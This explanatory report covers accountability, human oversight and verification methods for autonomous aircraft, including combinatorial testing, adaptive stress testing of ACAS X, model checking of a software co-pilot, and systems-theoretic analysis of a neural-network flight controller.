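Lacher and colleagues apply the idea to "Digital Flight", a proposed way of flying that would exist alongside today's visual and instrument rules. Each operator's software would keep its aircraft separated from all others, with no pilot or controller as a backup. The simplest version would use only the positions and velocities of other aircraft. More advanced versions would also exchange planned routes or coordinate manoeuvres directly. Digital Flight aircraft would give way to those flying under visual or instrument rules.

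A regulator could approve this only after settling who is accountable, to whom, and for what. The memorandum deals with the first two questions, and a companion paper proposes performance standards to answer the third. Lacher and colleagues separate two kinds of accountability:

- **Explicit accountability** is written down in a law, regulation or contract, and gives one party the power to hold another to account.
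- **Implicit accountability** comes from training, custom or the expectations of colleagues, and gives nobody that power. Pilots flying visually, for example, expect one another to follow the usual traffic pattern at an airfield.

The operator would be explicitly accountable to the regulator for separation, and implicitly to other operators and air traffic control. If the cargo aircraft in the head-on encounter had a near-collision under this scheme, accountability would depend on the cause.

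| Cause | Who answers | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| The operator had not kept the software up to date | Operator | Regulator |
| An outside company supplied poor traffic data | Data provider | Operator, and the regulator if it licenses such companies |
| The software did not perform as certified | Developer | Regulator explicitly, operator implicitly |
| The software met the standard, but the standard was inadequate | Regulator and the industry group that wrote the standard | The aviation community and the public, implicitly |
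| Another Digital Flight aircraft ignored the agreed practices | That aircraft's operator | Other operators implicitly, and the regulator if one of them complains |

In the second and third cases, the operator must also answer to the regulator for choosing a competent provider and an approved system. The courts decide separately who is liable for compensation. Lacher and colleagues see accountability mainly as a way to learn from failures and correct them, and warn that punishment discourages people from reporting mistakes.

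When people make the decisions, the aviation community accepts some ambiguity about who is accountable, because it trusts investigators to work out afterwards what went wrong. Lacher and colleagues expect the public to be less tolerant when software decides, so they want the main lines of accountability put in writing. They also caution that specifying too much could delay new kinds of operation without making them safer.

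They regard shared accountability as a sign that the task needs to be divided further, until each part has one accountable party. This could prevent the parties from blaming one another, but an accident can happen even if every part meets its requirements. Suppose the data provider's contract allows traffic data to be 5 seconds old, but the developer assumed at most 2. Both have done what they promised, and the aircraft may still turn too late. The operator would have to answer for combining their work, so the list of tasks needs to include checking that the parts fit together.

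### The rules in December 2026

US drone rules are moving responsibility from the pilot towards the organisation. Under Part 107, which dates from 2016, the remote pilot in command is responsible for compliance and generally has to keep the drone in sight. Flights beyond visual line of sight have needed individual waivers, which are limited in number and complex to obtain, according to National Law Review's *Drone Farms and Sky Rights*. Under the proposed Part 108, an authorised organisation would take responsibility for safety management, maintenance and oversight of its flights. A companion proposal, Part 146, would certify the companies that supply automated data services, according to *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, an analysis by AUVSI, the drone industry's association. Together, the two parts would write into law roles similar to the operator and data provider in NASA's scheme.

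The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025 and had 16 months, until 7 December 2026, to issue the final rule. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that on 3 December the rule was still under White House review, which had begun on 10 July. According to the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, the proposal concerns low-altitude flights, so it would not settle who answers for a large cargo aircraft at cruising height.

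Ryan explains that Part 108 would also require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to yield to drones in some circumstances. The exceptions include aircraft arriving at or leaving an airport, in the controlled airspace around busy airports, or over the most densely populated areas. The pilot of a light aircraft could therefore have a duty to avoid a drone that is too small to see in time, another case of responsibility without the means to fulfil it. The FAA reopened this part of the proposal for public comment in January 2026. A later report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between crewed and unmanned aircraft.

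In a 2023 opinion that Blanks and colleagues quote, the EU's aviation safety agency distinguished controlling an aircraft from commanding it, and insisted that "a human is always in command". Such an opinion is advice to the European Commission and has no legal force by itself. The EU's 2019 regulation on drone operations is more flexible. For medium-risk flights, the operator must name a remote pilot or, if the flight is autonomous, make sure that the operator's procedures allocate the pilot's tasks.

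ICAO's Council decides whether to delay the organization's operating standards for remotely piloted aircraft to November 2030, as recommended. Even once they apply, the standards cover only aircraft with a remote pilot, so they do not establish who would answer for an aircraft without one.

### Should a person always have the final say?

The main argument for human authority is that people can deal with situations that designers did not foresee. Neogi and colleagues cite a study of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions played a part in 55 per cent of these incidents, and in more than 45 per cent of those cases the crew had no checklist or procedure for the malfunction. Pilots therefore had to work out their own response to a malfunction in roughly a quarter of all the incidents. The study covers only incidents that pilots resolved, so it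 can't show how often pilots make things worse, but it suggests that software limited to known procedures would be a poor substitute for them. A person can also judge when an emergency justifies breaking a rule, and explain the decision afterwards.

However, final authority is of little use to a person who cannot act in time. For this reason, pilots must already follow a resolution advisory even if a controller tells them otherwise. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that oversight can create an illusion of control when it gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. The overseer may then become a scapegoat for the designers and the organisation.

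The crash in Tempe shows how hard it can be to tell a scapegoat from a negligent overseer. Accident investigators faulted both the operator's inattention and Uber's failure to guard against it. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Defenders of human authority can reply that a remote pilot can exercise command before take-off by choosing the aircraft's settings, approving its emergency routes or refusing to launch it. This argument works well for a predictable hazard such as a head-on encounter, but less well for unforeseen situations, which are the main reason for wanting a person in command.

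Critics have a similar problem, because removing the pilot's authority does not make the software better at handling a situation outside its design. They can reply that a pilot with no time to respond can't handle it either. Both sides are partly right, because they are mostly thinking of different emergencies. A person has time to diagnose a malfunction that develops over 20 minutes, but not to respond to a collision 20 seconds away. A person should therefore have the final say while there is time to use it. After that, the operator should answer for what the software does, along with the developer if the software did not perform as certified. Lacher and colleagues support this division, writing that people should be accountable at the points where they could affect the outcome.

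### Testing whether oversight is real

Gaube and colleagues give five conditions for effective oversight, three for monitoring and two for intervening. The table applies them to the remote pilot in the head-on encounter. That pilot needs to start 45 seconds ahead, or 30 seconds ahead if responding quickly to a red warning.

| Condition | 60 s to go | 25 s to go | Link lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right information is available | Yes | Yes | No |
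| The pilot can notice it | Yes, unless busy with another aircraft | Yes, unless busy with another aircraft | No |
| The pilot can interpret it correctly | Probably | Perhaps, under pressure | No |
| The pilot has the authority and skill to act | Yes | Yes | Only on paper |
| An effective action is still possible | Yes | No, too late for a full escape | No |

An operator could fill in such a table for each hazard before naming a pilot as responsible for it. A list of qualifications and equipment would not show the problem at 25 seconds, because the pilot still has the authority, skill and information.

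When nobody can oversee an action as it happens, people can still oversee the system that performs it. Gaube and colleagues describe three layers of oversight. In one of their examples, from air traffic control, AI predicts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, looks for conflicts and recommends solutions.

| Layer | Who oversees | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Controllers and their supervisors | Accept, change or reject a recommendation; switch off a faulty function |
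| Systemic | Experienced controllers, safety engineers and developers | Replay incidents, trace errors through the logs, retrain or redesign the system |
| Compliance | Safety and audit staff | Demand evidence, order corrections, suspend a system |

In this example, real-time oversight can fail if the controller and the supervisor are unsure which of them should intervene, or if the controller has too much work. Gaube and colleagues consider it almost unheard of for oversight to be impossible in air traffic control, and many organisations have a basic backup system for landing all aircraft safely. Their judgement is plausible when the AI is planning many minutes ahead, but it doesn't apply to an escape manoeuvre in the last few seconds. The example illustrates the framework and does not measure whether the three layers reduce accidents.

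Oversight of automatic escapes has to rely mainly on the systemic and compliance layers. They cannot save the first aircraft that makes a wrong manoeuvre, but they can keep others from repeating it. If a software fault causes one wrong escape in every 1,000 flights, a fleet that makes 200 flights a day will make a wrong escape about every five days. Engineers who review the logs once a month may find six. If they examine every automatic escape on the day it happens, and someone has the authority to ground the fleet, they can usually prevent a second wrong escape.

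## Why the interactions are too many to test one by one

Engineers have to find the fault before the flight to protect even the first aircraft from a wrong escape. The most direct way would be to test every situation in which the agents might act. A rough count shows how much testing this would take, though its inputs are illustrative and the total depends on them.

### Possible designs and possible situations

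The designer first has to choose an allocation, which assigns the five agents to the four steps from acquiring information to implementing a solution. If each step has one lead agent, and each of the other four either assists or takes no part, there are 5 × 2⁴ = 80 choices per step and 80⁴, or about 41 million, allocations. Many make no sense. For example, only the two onboard agents can fly the manoeuvre, so only they can lead the last step, which reduces the total to about 16 million.

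The designer can pick one allocation and test only that one, but it can still meet a very large number of situations. Suppose each agent can have any of these properties when the conflict begins:

| Property | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Health | Working, degraded, failed |
| Awareness of the hazard | Current, outdated, none |
| Response time | Under 5 s, 5–25 s, 25–60 s, over 60 s |

That gives 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 states per agent and 36⁵, or about 60 million, combinations for five agents. At one simulation a second, testing each combination once takes 1.9 years. Repeating the tests for 1,000 encounter geometries (different positions, speeds and headings of the two aircraft) takes about 1,900 years.

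Computers can run simulations in parallel, and 10,000 at a time would finish the work in 70 days, so these totals alone don't rule out exhaustive testing. But someone also has to check whether each result is correct. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that this often makes a test much slower than the software being tested. A program can easily tell whether two aircraft collided, but not whether a sharp turn was the best choice.

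### What the count leaves out

The 60 million combinations describe the agents at one moment and don't include the order in which their commands arrive. The five agents' commands can arrive in 120 different orders if each agent sends one, and in 113,400 if each sends two. At one simulation a second, testing every combination in all 113,400 orders would take about 217,000 years for a single geometry.

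Authority can also pass between agents repeatedly. If the system reviews the allocation every 10 seconds during the 115-second encounter, it makes 11 reviews after the start. With five possible agents at each review, there are about 49 million possible sequences. The allocation rule excludes most of them, but a link that drops and returns several times could produce a sequence that nobody planned.

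Grouping continuous values into ranges hides important differences. In the worked example with the 45-second alert, the remote pilot had 22 seconds to get a command to the aircraft. Responses of 21 and 24 seconds fall in the same range here, but only the 21-second response is in time. The 1,000 geometries are coarse too. Tabassum and Bai needed six numbers to describe an encounter, and using just three values for each number already gives 729 geometries, while using ten gives a million.

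People don't respond the same way every time, so one run per combination isn't enough. If a pilot misreads the display in one encounter out of 100, testers need about 300 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the error at least once. They can't speed up these runs if the pilot is a real person. Running each of the 60 million combinations once would take 220 years with one pilot and 115 seconds per encounter.

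Software that learns creates a similar problem. The US National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014) explains that an adaptive system's response to the same inputs can change over time, so a test result may not be repeatable. If the developer updates the software every month, the version being tested will be replaced before a 70-day test campaign ends. Testing the learned component by itself doesn't solve this, because the results don't automatically apply to the whole system, as Lin and Logsdon (2026) caution in *Verification and Validation for AI-Enabled Autonomy*, a student poster prepared with a NASA mentor.

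The other aircraft may have its own agents and its own allocation rule, which its designer may not have published. If it also has 60 million combinations, the pair has 3.7 million billion. Each aircraft's manoeuvre can also change what the other does next.

Even a complete list of known combinations would omit situations that nobody has thought of. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, call these "unknown unknowns" and note that designers can't model an aspect of the environment they don't know about.

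### Two correct agents that fail together

Timing can cause a failure even when both agents follow sensible rules. Suppose the onboard automation and the ground-station automation each announce a manoeuvre one second before acting on it. An agent that receives the other's notice first delays its own manoeuvre by 10 seconds, so the aircraft doesn't get conflicting commands. A message takes 0.25 seconds to cross the link, and the aircraft needs 20 seconds to manoeuvre.

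| Time to go | Onboard automation | Ground-station automation |
|---|---|---|
| 30.0 s | Announces an escape | |
| 29.9 s | | Announces the pilot's command |
| 29.75 s | | Receives the aircraft's notice and holds the command |
| 29.65 s | Receives the ground station's notice and holds the escape | |
| 19.75 s | | Stops waiting and sends the command |
| 19.65 s | Stops waiting and begins the escape | |

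Both manoeuvres now start too late, and they may also conflict, which the rules were supposed to prevent. If the ground station had made its announcement half a second later, it would have received the aircraft's notice first and held back the pilot's command, and the aircraft would have escaped in time.

The failure occurs only when the two agents make their announcements within 0.25 seconds of each other. If each announcement is equally likely at any moment in the same 10 seconds, that happens in about one encounter in 20. In a laboratory where a cable cuts the delay to 0.01 seconds, it happens in about one in 500, so a hundred laboratory runs would have an 82 per cent chance of missing it. Testing each agent separately would never show it. Testing all 60 million combinations could also miss it, because the agents' health, awareness and response-time ranges are the same whether or not their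 announcements cross.

This problem is hard to find, but a designer who has found it can fix it by giving one agent priority when notices cross, much as TCAS II uses transponder addresses to break a tie.

A British Army Watchkeeper drone crashed after its computer and its pilot took conflicting actions. *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 212135*, a user-edited Aviation Safety Network entry, places the accident near West Wales Airport on 13 June 2018. Forces News reports that the drone landed beyond its touchdown point, but the computer didn't detect the landing. Near the end of the runway, the computer aborted the landing, and the drone powered up and climbed away. The pilot cut the engine 12 metres above the ground. The drone glided over a road and hit a tree 900 metres beyond its intended location.

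Going around is sensible for an aircraft that hasn't landed and is running out of runway, and cutting the engine is sensible for one that is on the ground and accelerating towards the runway's end, but together they left the drone in the air without power. The Forces News account implies that it would have completed the go-around safely if the pilot hadn't intervened. The interaction wasn't the only failure, though, because the computer had already failed to detect the touchdown.

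Another Watchkeeper had crashed at the same airport in October 2014 after the opposite error. According to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors*, the system registered a landing while the drone was still on approach and pitched it into the ground. Because the weather was deteriorating, the crew had selected an override to prevent the system from aborting the landing, according to another user-edited entry, Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 181240*.

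A stricter test for touchdown would make the 2014 error less likely but the 2018 error more likely. An engineer who changes that test therefore also has to check how it affects the go-around, the override and the pilot's response. That requires understanding the whole system, and Janes reports that the UK Ministry of Defence was criticised for "not fully understanding how the Watchkeeper works".

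### The statistical limit

Instead of listing situations, engineers can run many representative flights and count the failures. If failures occur at a constant rate of r per hour, the probability of T hours without one is e^(−rT). To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below r, the test has to be long enough that a system failing at exactly that rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing:

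e^(−rT) = 0.05, so T ≈ 3 ÷ r.

For a failure rate of one in a billion hours, the required test time T is about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years for one aircraft. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 342 years. One failure during the test raises the requirement to 4.7 billion hours, and a change to the software means the test must start again.

Leahy and colleagues give the example of a much weaker target, less than one accident per million hours for a road vehicle, which would still take 3 million accident-free hours to show. They note that gathering enough data would mean operating unverified systems for a long time.

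Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, use the same exponential model with a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculate that the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear when testing one copy of such a system, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies. Even then, one failure would give only a very uncertain estimate of the failure rate.

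The paper also examines whether engineers can reach the target sooner by fixing faults and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years of testing.

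Separately written versions of a program can fail together because their programmers can make the same mistake. Suppose three teams each write a version, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

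Testing can't establish independence at the required level either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. Independence predicts about three joint failures in ten billion hours, but the true rate might be one in ten million hours. An engineer who assumed independence would then underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 300, and a test lasting a century would probably show no joint failures at either rate. Multiplying the remote pilot's failure rate by the onboard automation's also assumes independence, which is unsafe because a false altitude could mislead both.

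The limit is less severe for a function that seldom has to act. If an aircraft meets a serious conflict once in 10,000 hours, one failure in a billion hours corresponds to one in 100,000 conflicts. Engineers need about 300,000 successful encounters to show that rate, which takes three and a half days at one simulation a second. Butler and Finelli find a similar effect for a system that receives one input a day. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years.

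This result depends on the simulation containing the right mix of conflicts and realistic human behaviour. It also covers only the times when the aircraft needs to escape. A collision-avoidance function must stay inactive for the rest of the flight, when a false activation at any moment could cause an accident. Showing that such accidents happen less than once in a billion hours still takes billions of hours of testing.

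Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that engineers can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" levels of reliability. Both views are compatible with Butler and Finelli's argument, which rules out direct statistical proof of extreme reliability but not measurement of more ordinary failure rates.

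### What engineers must prove to discard a combination

Many of the 60 million combinations are impossible or make no difference. For example, an agent that has failed completely can't act, so its awareness and response time no longer matter. Each agent then has 25 distinct states instead of 36, which reduces the total to under 10 million.

This reduction, like other shortcuts, needs proof. It is valid only if a failed agent stops sending commands and readings. On the 737 MAX, the faulty sensor kept sending readings, and MCAS acted on them. The engineer would therefore have to prove that no failure can produce a command or reading that another agent uses.

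| Reason to discard a combination | What the engineer has to prove | How the reasoning can fail |
|---|---|---|
| It can't occur | No sequence of events leads to it, even after a fault | A controller may seem unable to know about a light aircraft without a transponder, but its pilot could have reported by radio |
| It is equivalent to another | Both lead to equally safe outcomes, whatever happens next | Mirror-image encounters can differ, because a pilot generally has to give way to an aircraft converging from the right |
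| A harder case covers it | Success in the harder case guarantees success in this one | A slow pilot may seem to be the harder case, but a slower response would have prevented the crossed notices |

Proving that two situations are equivalent is especially difficult because they can look identical and then develop differently. In the example with the crossed notices, an aircraft holding its escape flies straight ahead whether its timer has one second left or nine. If the link then fails, the aircraft may have enough time to escape with one second left on the timer but not with nine. The proof has to include the timers and any other stored information that affects later decisions.

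Engineers could save far more work by proving that every dangerous interaction involves only two agents. Five agents form 10 pairs, each with 36² = 1,296 combinations, which leaves 12,960 to test for each geometry. But the collision at Überlingen resulted from the actions of a controller, two crews and their collision-avoidance systems, so testing pairs could have missed it. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that accurate reliability analysis is practical only if few components interact and their failures affect one another in simple ways. The designer therefore has to limit the interactions from the start.

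Such proofs are usually about a model of the system, so engineers also have to show that the model matches the real aircraft and its surroundings. Leahy and colleagues add that many autonomous systems decide what to do using their own simplified model of the environment, and that it isn't clear how to verify that model.

### From testing every state to checking in flight

In 2014, the National Research Council wrote that approving an aviation system normally means comprehensively examining every system state in all known conditions. It judged this "neither practical nor feasible" for adaptive systems and for those that can respond differently to the same input. The FAA's software guidance at the time involved extensive testing of every logic path, which the council found could not scale to the most complex software. Faster computers would not be enough, because the number of possible behaviours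 grows exponentially.

The council also questioned assessing the aircraft and its crew separately. Separate assessments had worked while people made nearly all the important decisions, but they can't show what happens when people and software share those decisions. The council expected simulations of millions of scenarios to help measure risk, although it warned that even a statistical evaluation might not be adequate for an autonomous system.

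A later NASA-led project, with Boeing as principal investigator, set out to plan the verification methods that aviation will need by 2045. The project's page, Boeing and NASA's *2022 Autonomy Verification & Validation Workshop*, predicts that people will move from controlling aircraft to monitoring them, and that safety checks will increasingly continue during flight. The resulting report describes using autonomous systems alongside people as a source of new safety and regulatory challenges, according to UT Austin Center for Autonomy's *Autonomy Verification & Validation Roadmap and Vision 2045*.

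The project also asked how engineers will account for the "implicit contributions to safety" that people make today. For example, a controller might repeat an instruction after hearing hesitation in a pilot's voice, though no written requirement calls for it. Software that replaces the controller could pass every test based on the written requirements and still lack that safeguard.

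## What can be shown without testing every interaction

Engineers can cover every combination of two or three of the agents' states with few tests, though they can't test every combination of all the states. They can also search simulations for failures, prove properties of a simplified model, work out on paper how one agent's command could defeat another's, and watch people at work in a simulator. Each method rests on assumptions that it can't verify, so engineers have to combine several methods in a safety argument.

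### Covering every pair or triple

The 60 million combinations come from 15 factors: the health, awareness and response time of each of the five agents. Combinatorial testing is useful because a fault seldom depends on all 15 factors. If a fault appears whenever the controller's information is outdated and the remote pilot is slow, any test with those two values will trigger it, whatever the other 13 values are. Each test contains 105 pairs of values, so a small set of tests can include every possible pair.

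That set needs at least 16 tests, because the response times of any two agents have 4 × 4 = 16 combinations and each test covers only one of them. Twenty-two tests are enough. The first 16 come from an orthogonal array, a standard table that contains all 16 combinations of response times for every two agents. Each agent's health and awareness vary along with its response time, and six more tests cover the pairs of values still missing within each agent.

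Covering every triple takes at least 64 tests, and 450 are enough. A set of 450 random tests would miss fewer than one triple on average, so at least one such set must miss none. Software that selects the tests deliberately would probably need fewer. The same reasoning gives a sufficient number of tests for covering every combination of six factors. The last column below uses these sufficient numbers and assumes one simulation a second.

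| What the tests cover | Fewest possible tests | Enough tests | Time for 1,000 geometries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 16 | 22 | 6 hours |
| Every triple | 64 | 450 | 5 days |
| Every six factors | 3,072 | 35,000 | 1.1 years |
| All 15 factors | 60 million | 60 million | 1,900 years |

The number of tests stays small even with more factors. In an example from *Combinatorial Testing*, as few as 45 tests cover every pair of values across 20 factors with five values each.

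According to NIST, the US standards institute, one or two factors trigger most software failures, and progressively fewer failures need three or more. In six studies that NIST compared, the largest number of factors needed to trigger any failure ranged from four to six. One of the six studies concerned TCAS software, but its researchers had planted the errors. NIST's *Our Research Program* describes later work on thousands of failure reports, in which all or nearly all failures involved no more than six factors. If the same limit held for the five agents, 35,000 tests per geometry would trigger every fault that depends on these 15 factors. Running 10,000 simulations in parallel could cover 1,000 geometries in about an hour.

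The limit may not hold for accidents that also involve people, such as the one at Überlingen. NIST's counts come from software, and these accidents could involve more factors.

Tests can also miss a fault when an agent has failed. One of the 22 tests might pair a slow controller with a remote pilot whose information is outdated but who has also failed completely. The test includes this pair, but the pilot does nothing, so the two never interact. If each agent fails in a third of the tests, all five can act in only about 13 per cent of them, or roughly three of the 22. The designer must therefore require each pair to appear in a test where both agents can act.

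Timing is a more serious gap. In the earlier example, two agents held back for each other because their notices crossed within a quarter of a second, and none of the 15 factors describes that. A designer could easily add a sixteenth factor for whether notices cross, but only if someone had already thought of the problem.

### Searching for the likeliest failures

Adaptive stress testing can find dangerous sequences of events that nobody has listed. Engineers supply a simulator, a definition of failure and a model of how likely each event is. A search algorithm then runs the simulator thousands of times, changing the random events and learning which changes bring the aircraft closer to failure. It outputs a set of complete encounters that end in failure, with the most probable first.

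*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X. Failure meant a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. In essence, each simulated encounter gets the score

log of its probability + a bonus for a near-collision, or − the miss distance if there is none.

Until the search finds a failure, the miss distance guides it, because a 600-foot miss scores better than a 2,000-foot miss. Among encounters that fail, the first term favours those in which the flying is less unusual. The search controls the simulator through the seeds of its random number generators. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) attributes this choice to the complexity of the simulator's sensor, aircraft and pilot models.

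The study also ran ACAS X and TCAS II side by side and searched for encounters in which one failed and the other didn't. These searches kept the ten best-scoring paths from each starting situation.

| Search | Starting situations | Near-collisions found |
|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft with ACAS X | 100 | In 18 situations |
| Three aircraft with ACAS X | 100 | In 25 situations |
| ACAS X fails, TCAS II succeeds | 2,700 | 28 paths, from 10 situations |
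| TCAS II fails, ACAS X succeeds | 2,700 | 39 paths, from 22 situations |

In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, ordinary random simulation found no near-collisions in the same computing time as the search.

These counts are not accident rates, because the encounters started from situations likely to lead to a near-collision and the search then steered them towards one. To estimate a rate, engineers still need random simulation. In one set of 75 million simulated encounters that the study cites, the probability of a near-collision was 0.044 per cent with TCAS II and 0.036 per cent with ACAS X. The search helps explain the remaining failures. In several, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. In others, ACAS X gave its order later than TCAS II did. The delay reduces unnecessary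 alerts but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

In one result from the three-aircraft searches, each agent acted correctly but together they failed. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so an aircraft between two others can receive contradictory messages. Normally it stays level while the other two climb or descend around it. In the encounters the search found, all three aircraft received contradictory messages and were ordered to hold the same vertical rate, so their vertical separation did not increase. A test with two aircraft could not have shown this. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it, which suggests that the search can find real weaknesses, though this one was not new.

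The search can only find failures that the simulator can produce. Here the sensors had no errors, and every pilot followed orders exactly, after a delay of five seconds for a first order and three for a later one. The search therefore left out crews like the Tupolev's, who manoeuvre against their orders. A search that finds nothing also doesn't show that no failure exists, because the algorithm may have missed one.

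For the unmanned aircraft, engineers could let the search choose when each agent sends its notice and how long the link takes to deliver it. The search would probably find the crossed notices quickly, since about one random encounter in 20 contains them. The method would be more useful for a failure that needs several unlikely delays in a row.

### Proving properties of a simplified model

A model checker is a program that explores every state a model can reach, however improbable. It either confirms that a property always holds or produces a sequence of steps that breaks it. The checker will find the crossed notices if the model includes them.

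Webster, Cameron and colleagues used this method at the University of Liverpool on software that directs an unmanned aircraft from the airport ramp to landing (*Towards Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Formal Model Checking and Simulation*). The software consists of 23 plans, each with a trigger, a condition and a list of actions. One plan starts when a sensor reports an aircraft approaching head-on. The software then stores the current phase of flight, switches to emergency avoidance, and returns to the stored phase when the alert ends.

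An earlier model by Webster and colleagues contained only the messages that the software receives, such as "aircraft approaching head on". They could use it to check whether the software responds to an alert or waits for clearance to take off, but not whether it obeys a rule of the air that sets a minimum distance of 500 feet, because the model had no distances. They therefore added a physical model of the aircraft's surroundings and proved that the software always keeps at least 500 feet from an intruding aircraft. They used flight simulations to check whether the physical model was accurate.

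The proof covers every encounter the model can represent, which no number of test flights could do. But an alert triggers the avoidance plan, so the result depends on how the model treats the sensor. If a real sensor misses a light aircraft, the avoidance plan doesn't start, and the software can break the 500-foot rule even though it follows its plans correctly.

### A proof about a pilot and a software co-pilot

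A NASA-funded project extended model checking to a team that includes a person. In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021), Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues designed a software co-pilot for an air taxi that determines its position using satellite navigation, a laser scanner and an inertial unit. If the satellite position becomes unreliable among tall buildings, the co-pilot warns the human pilot and recommends another sensor, but the pilot makes the final decision. In a second scenario, the co-pilot proposes other landing sites after an aborted landing.

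The proof has two stages. In the first, the researchers wrote one list of requirements for the co-pilot and another for the pilot, and proved nine properties of the team on the condition that both meet their lists:

- the pilot responds to every warning of an unreliable sensor;
- there is never exactly one reliable sensor (three properties, one for each sensor);
- the co-pilot recommends the sensor in use unless it becomes unreliable;
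- if the pilot agrees that the sensor in use is unreliable and the co-pilot has recommended another, the aircraft switches to the recommended one;
- if the pilot disagrees, the aircraft doesn't switch;
- an unreliable sensor stays in use only if the pilot disagreed with the warning, the sensor has only just become unreliable, or no reliable sensor was available a moment earlier;
- the sensor in use is one of those on board.

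Some of these properties are weaker than they sound. The first repeats what the researchers assumed about the pilot. The next three follow from the definition of "reliable". A sensor counts as reliable if the position it reports agrees with that of at least one other, so two sensors with the same error would both qualify. The properties that protect the pilot's decision are more useful. They show that the pilot has authority over the choice, but they also allow a mistaken pilot to keep using a bad sensor.

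In the second stage, the researchers translated the co-pilot's program into a form that a model checker could read and ran 50 queries, 24 on the sensor scenario and 26 on the aborted landing. They had to include a rough description of how the aircraft flies, because without it the checker produced impossible cases, such as an aircraft that stayed on the ground at full throttle.

The proofs and simulations exposed nine errors: five in the co-pilot's design, two in the translation, one in the co-pilot's requirements and one in the assumptions about the pilot. One error let the throttle exceed its maximum because the program had no rule for a setting of exactly 0.9. Another let the co-pilot recommend a sensor without checking that it was reliable. The requirements used in the first stage included that check, so the team properties didn't apply to the program as written. One translation error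 was more worrying because it made false properties pass, and the researchers noticed it only because they knew those properties should fail. It is good practice to give a model checker some statements known to be false and confirm that it rejects them.

A remote pilot may take 25 seconds to respond, or may never respond. The 2021 model didn't include late or missing responses. According to Davis, in *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, the project later analysed faults such as a delayed response. The team also added a function that learns how early a pilot prefers to be warned about a doubtful sensor, and proved the co-pilot's requirements again. That is encouraging for software that changes in service, but the function adjusted only one threshold, and a system that learns new manoeuvres would be much harder to prove safe.

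### Looking for unsafe commands

Model checking needs a list of properties, and somebody has to know what belongs on it. Systems-theoretic process analysis is a way to draw up that list. Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who can command whom, and consider four ways in which each command could be unsafe:

- an agent gives it when it shouldn't;
- an agent doesn't give it when it should;
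- it comes too early or too late;
- it lasts too long or stops too soon.

Analysts then look for the causes of each unsafe command and write a requirement to prevent it. The method applies even when no part fails, so it suits conflicts between agents that all work as designed.

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, applied it to a planned flight test on either the VISTA, the modified F-16 on which Singletary and colleagues tested their filter, or a Learjet. The test was hypothetical. A neural network would fly the aircraft into formation with a crewed lead aircraft, and three agents could correct it:

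- a run-time assurance filter, which changes the network's commands as little as possible to avoid the lead aircraft and stay inside a geofence;
- an envelope monitor, which disconnects both the network and the filter if the aircraft exceeds limits on quantities such as load, speed or bank;
- a safety pilot on board, who can take control at any time and receives it whenever the monitor disconnects the others.

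The list of unsafe commands includes a correction from the filter that exceeds the monitor's limits. Suppose, for illustration, that the filter may command a turn at 4 g but the monitor allows only 3 g. The network closes on the lead aircraft too fast, and the filter begins a 4 g turn away. As the load passes 3 g, the monitor disconnects the filter, and the safety pilot suddenly has control of an aircraft on a collision course. The filter and the monitor each acted correctly, but together they removed the collision protection when the aircraft needed it most.

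The study's remedy is to require the filter to work entirely within the monitor's limits. Moving 150 metres sideways takes roughly 2.8 seconds in a level 4 g turn and 3.3 seconds at 3 g, so at 3 g the filter has to act about half a second earlier. It also needs a margin so that a gust doesn't push the load over the limit. But the filter is also required to act only when necessary, and the earlier it acts, the more often it will interrupt a network that would have turned away by itself. Hobbs and colleagues leave the size of the margin to be settled in design.

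The safety pilot can cause the opposite problem by taking over while the filter still has the situation under control. In a flight test this only wastes a test run. The study attributes this to pilots not knowing the limits well enough, and requires a briefing on those limits before every flight.

The other kinds of unsafe command produce less obvious requirements. If someone switches the filter off and then on again when the aircraft is already too close to the lead, there may be no safe correction left, so the controls must check the distance and warn the crew first. If the filter's calculation overruns its time slot, the correction arrives late, so the calculation must take only part of the slot. If the status display wrongly shows that the network is still flying the aircraft, the pilot may not take control, and then nobody is flying it.

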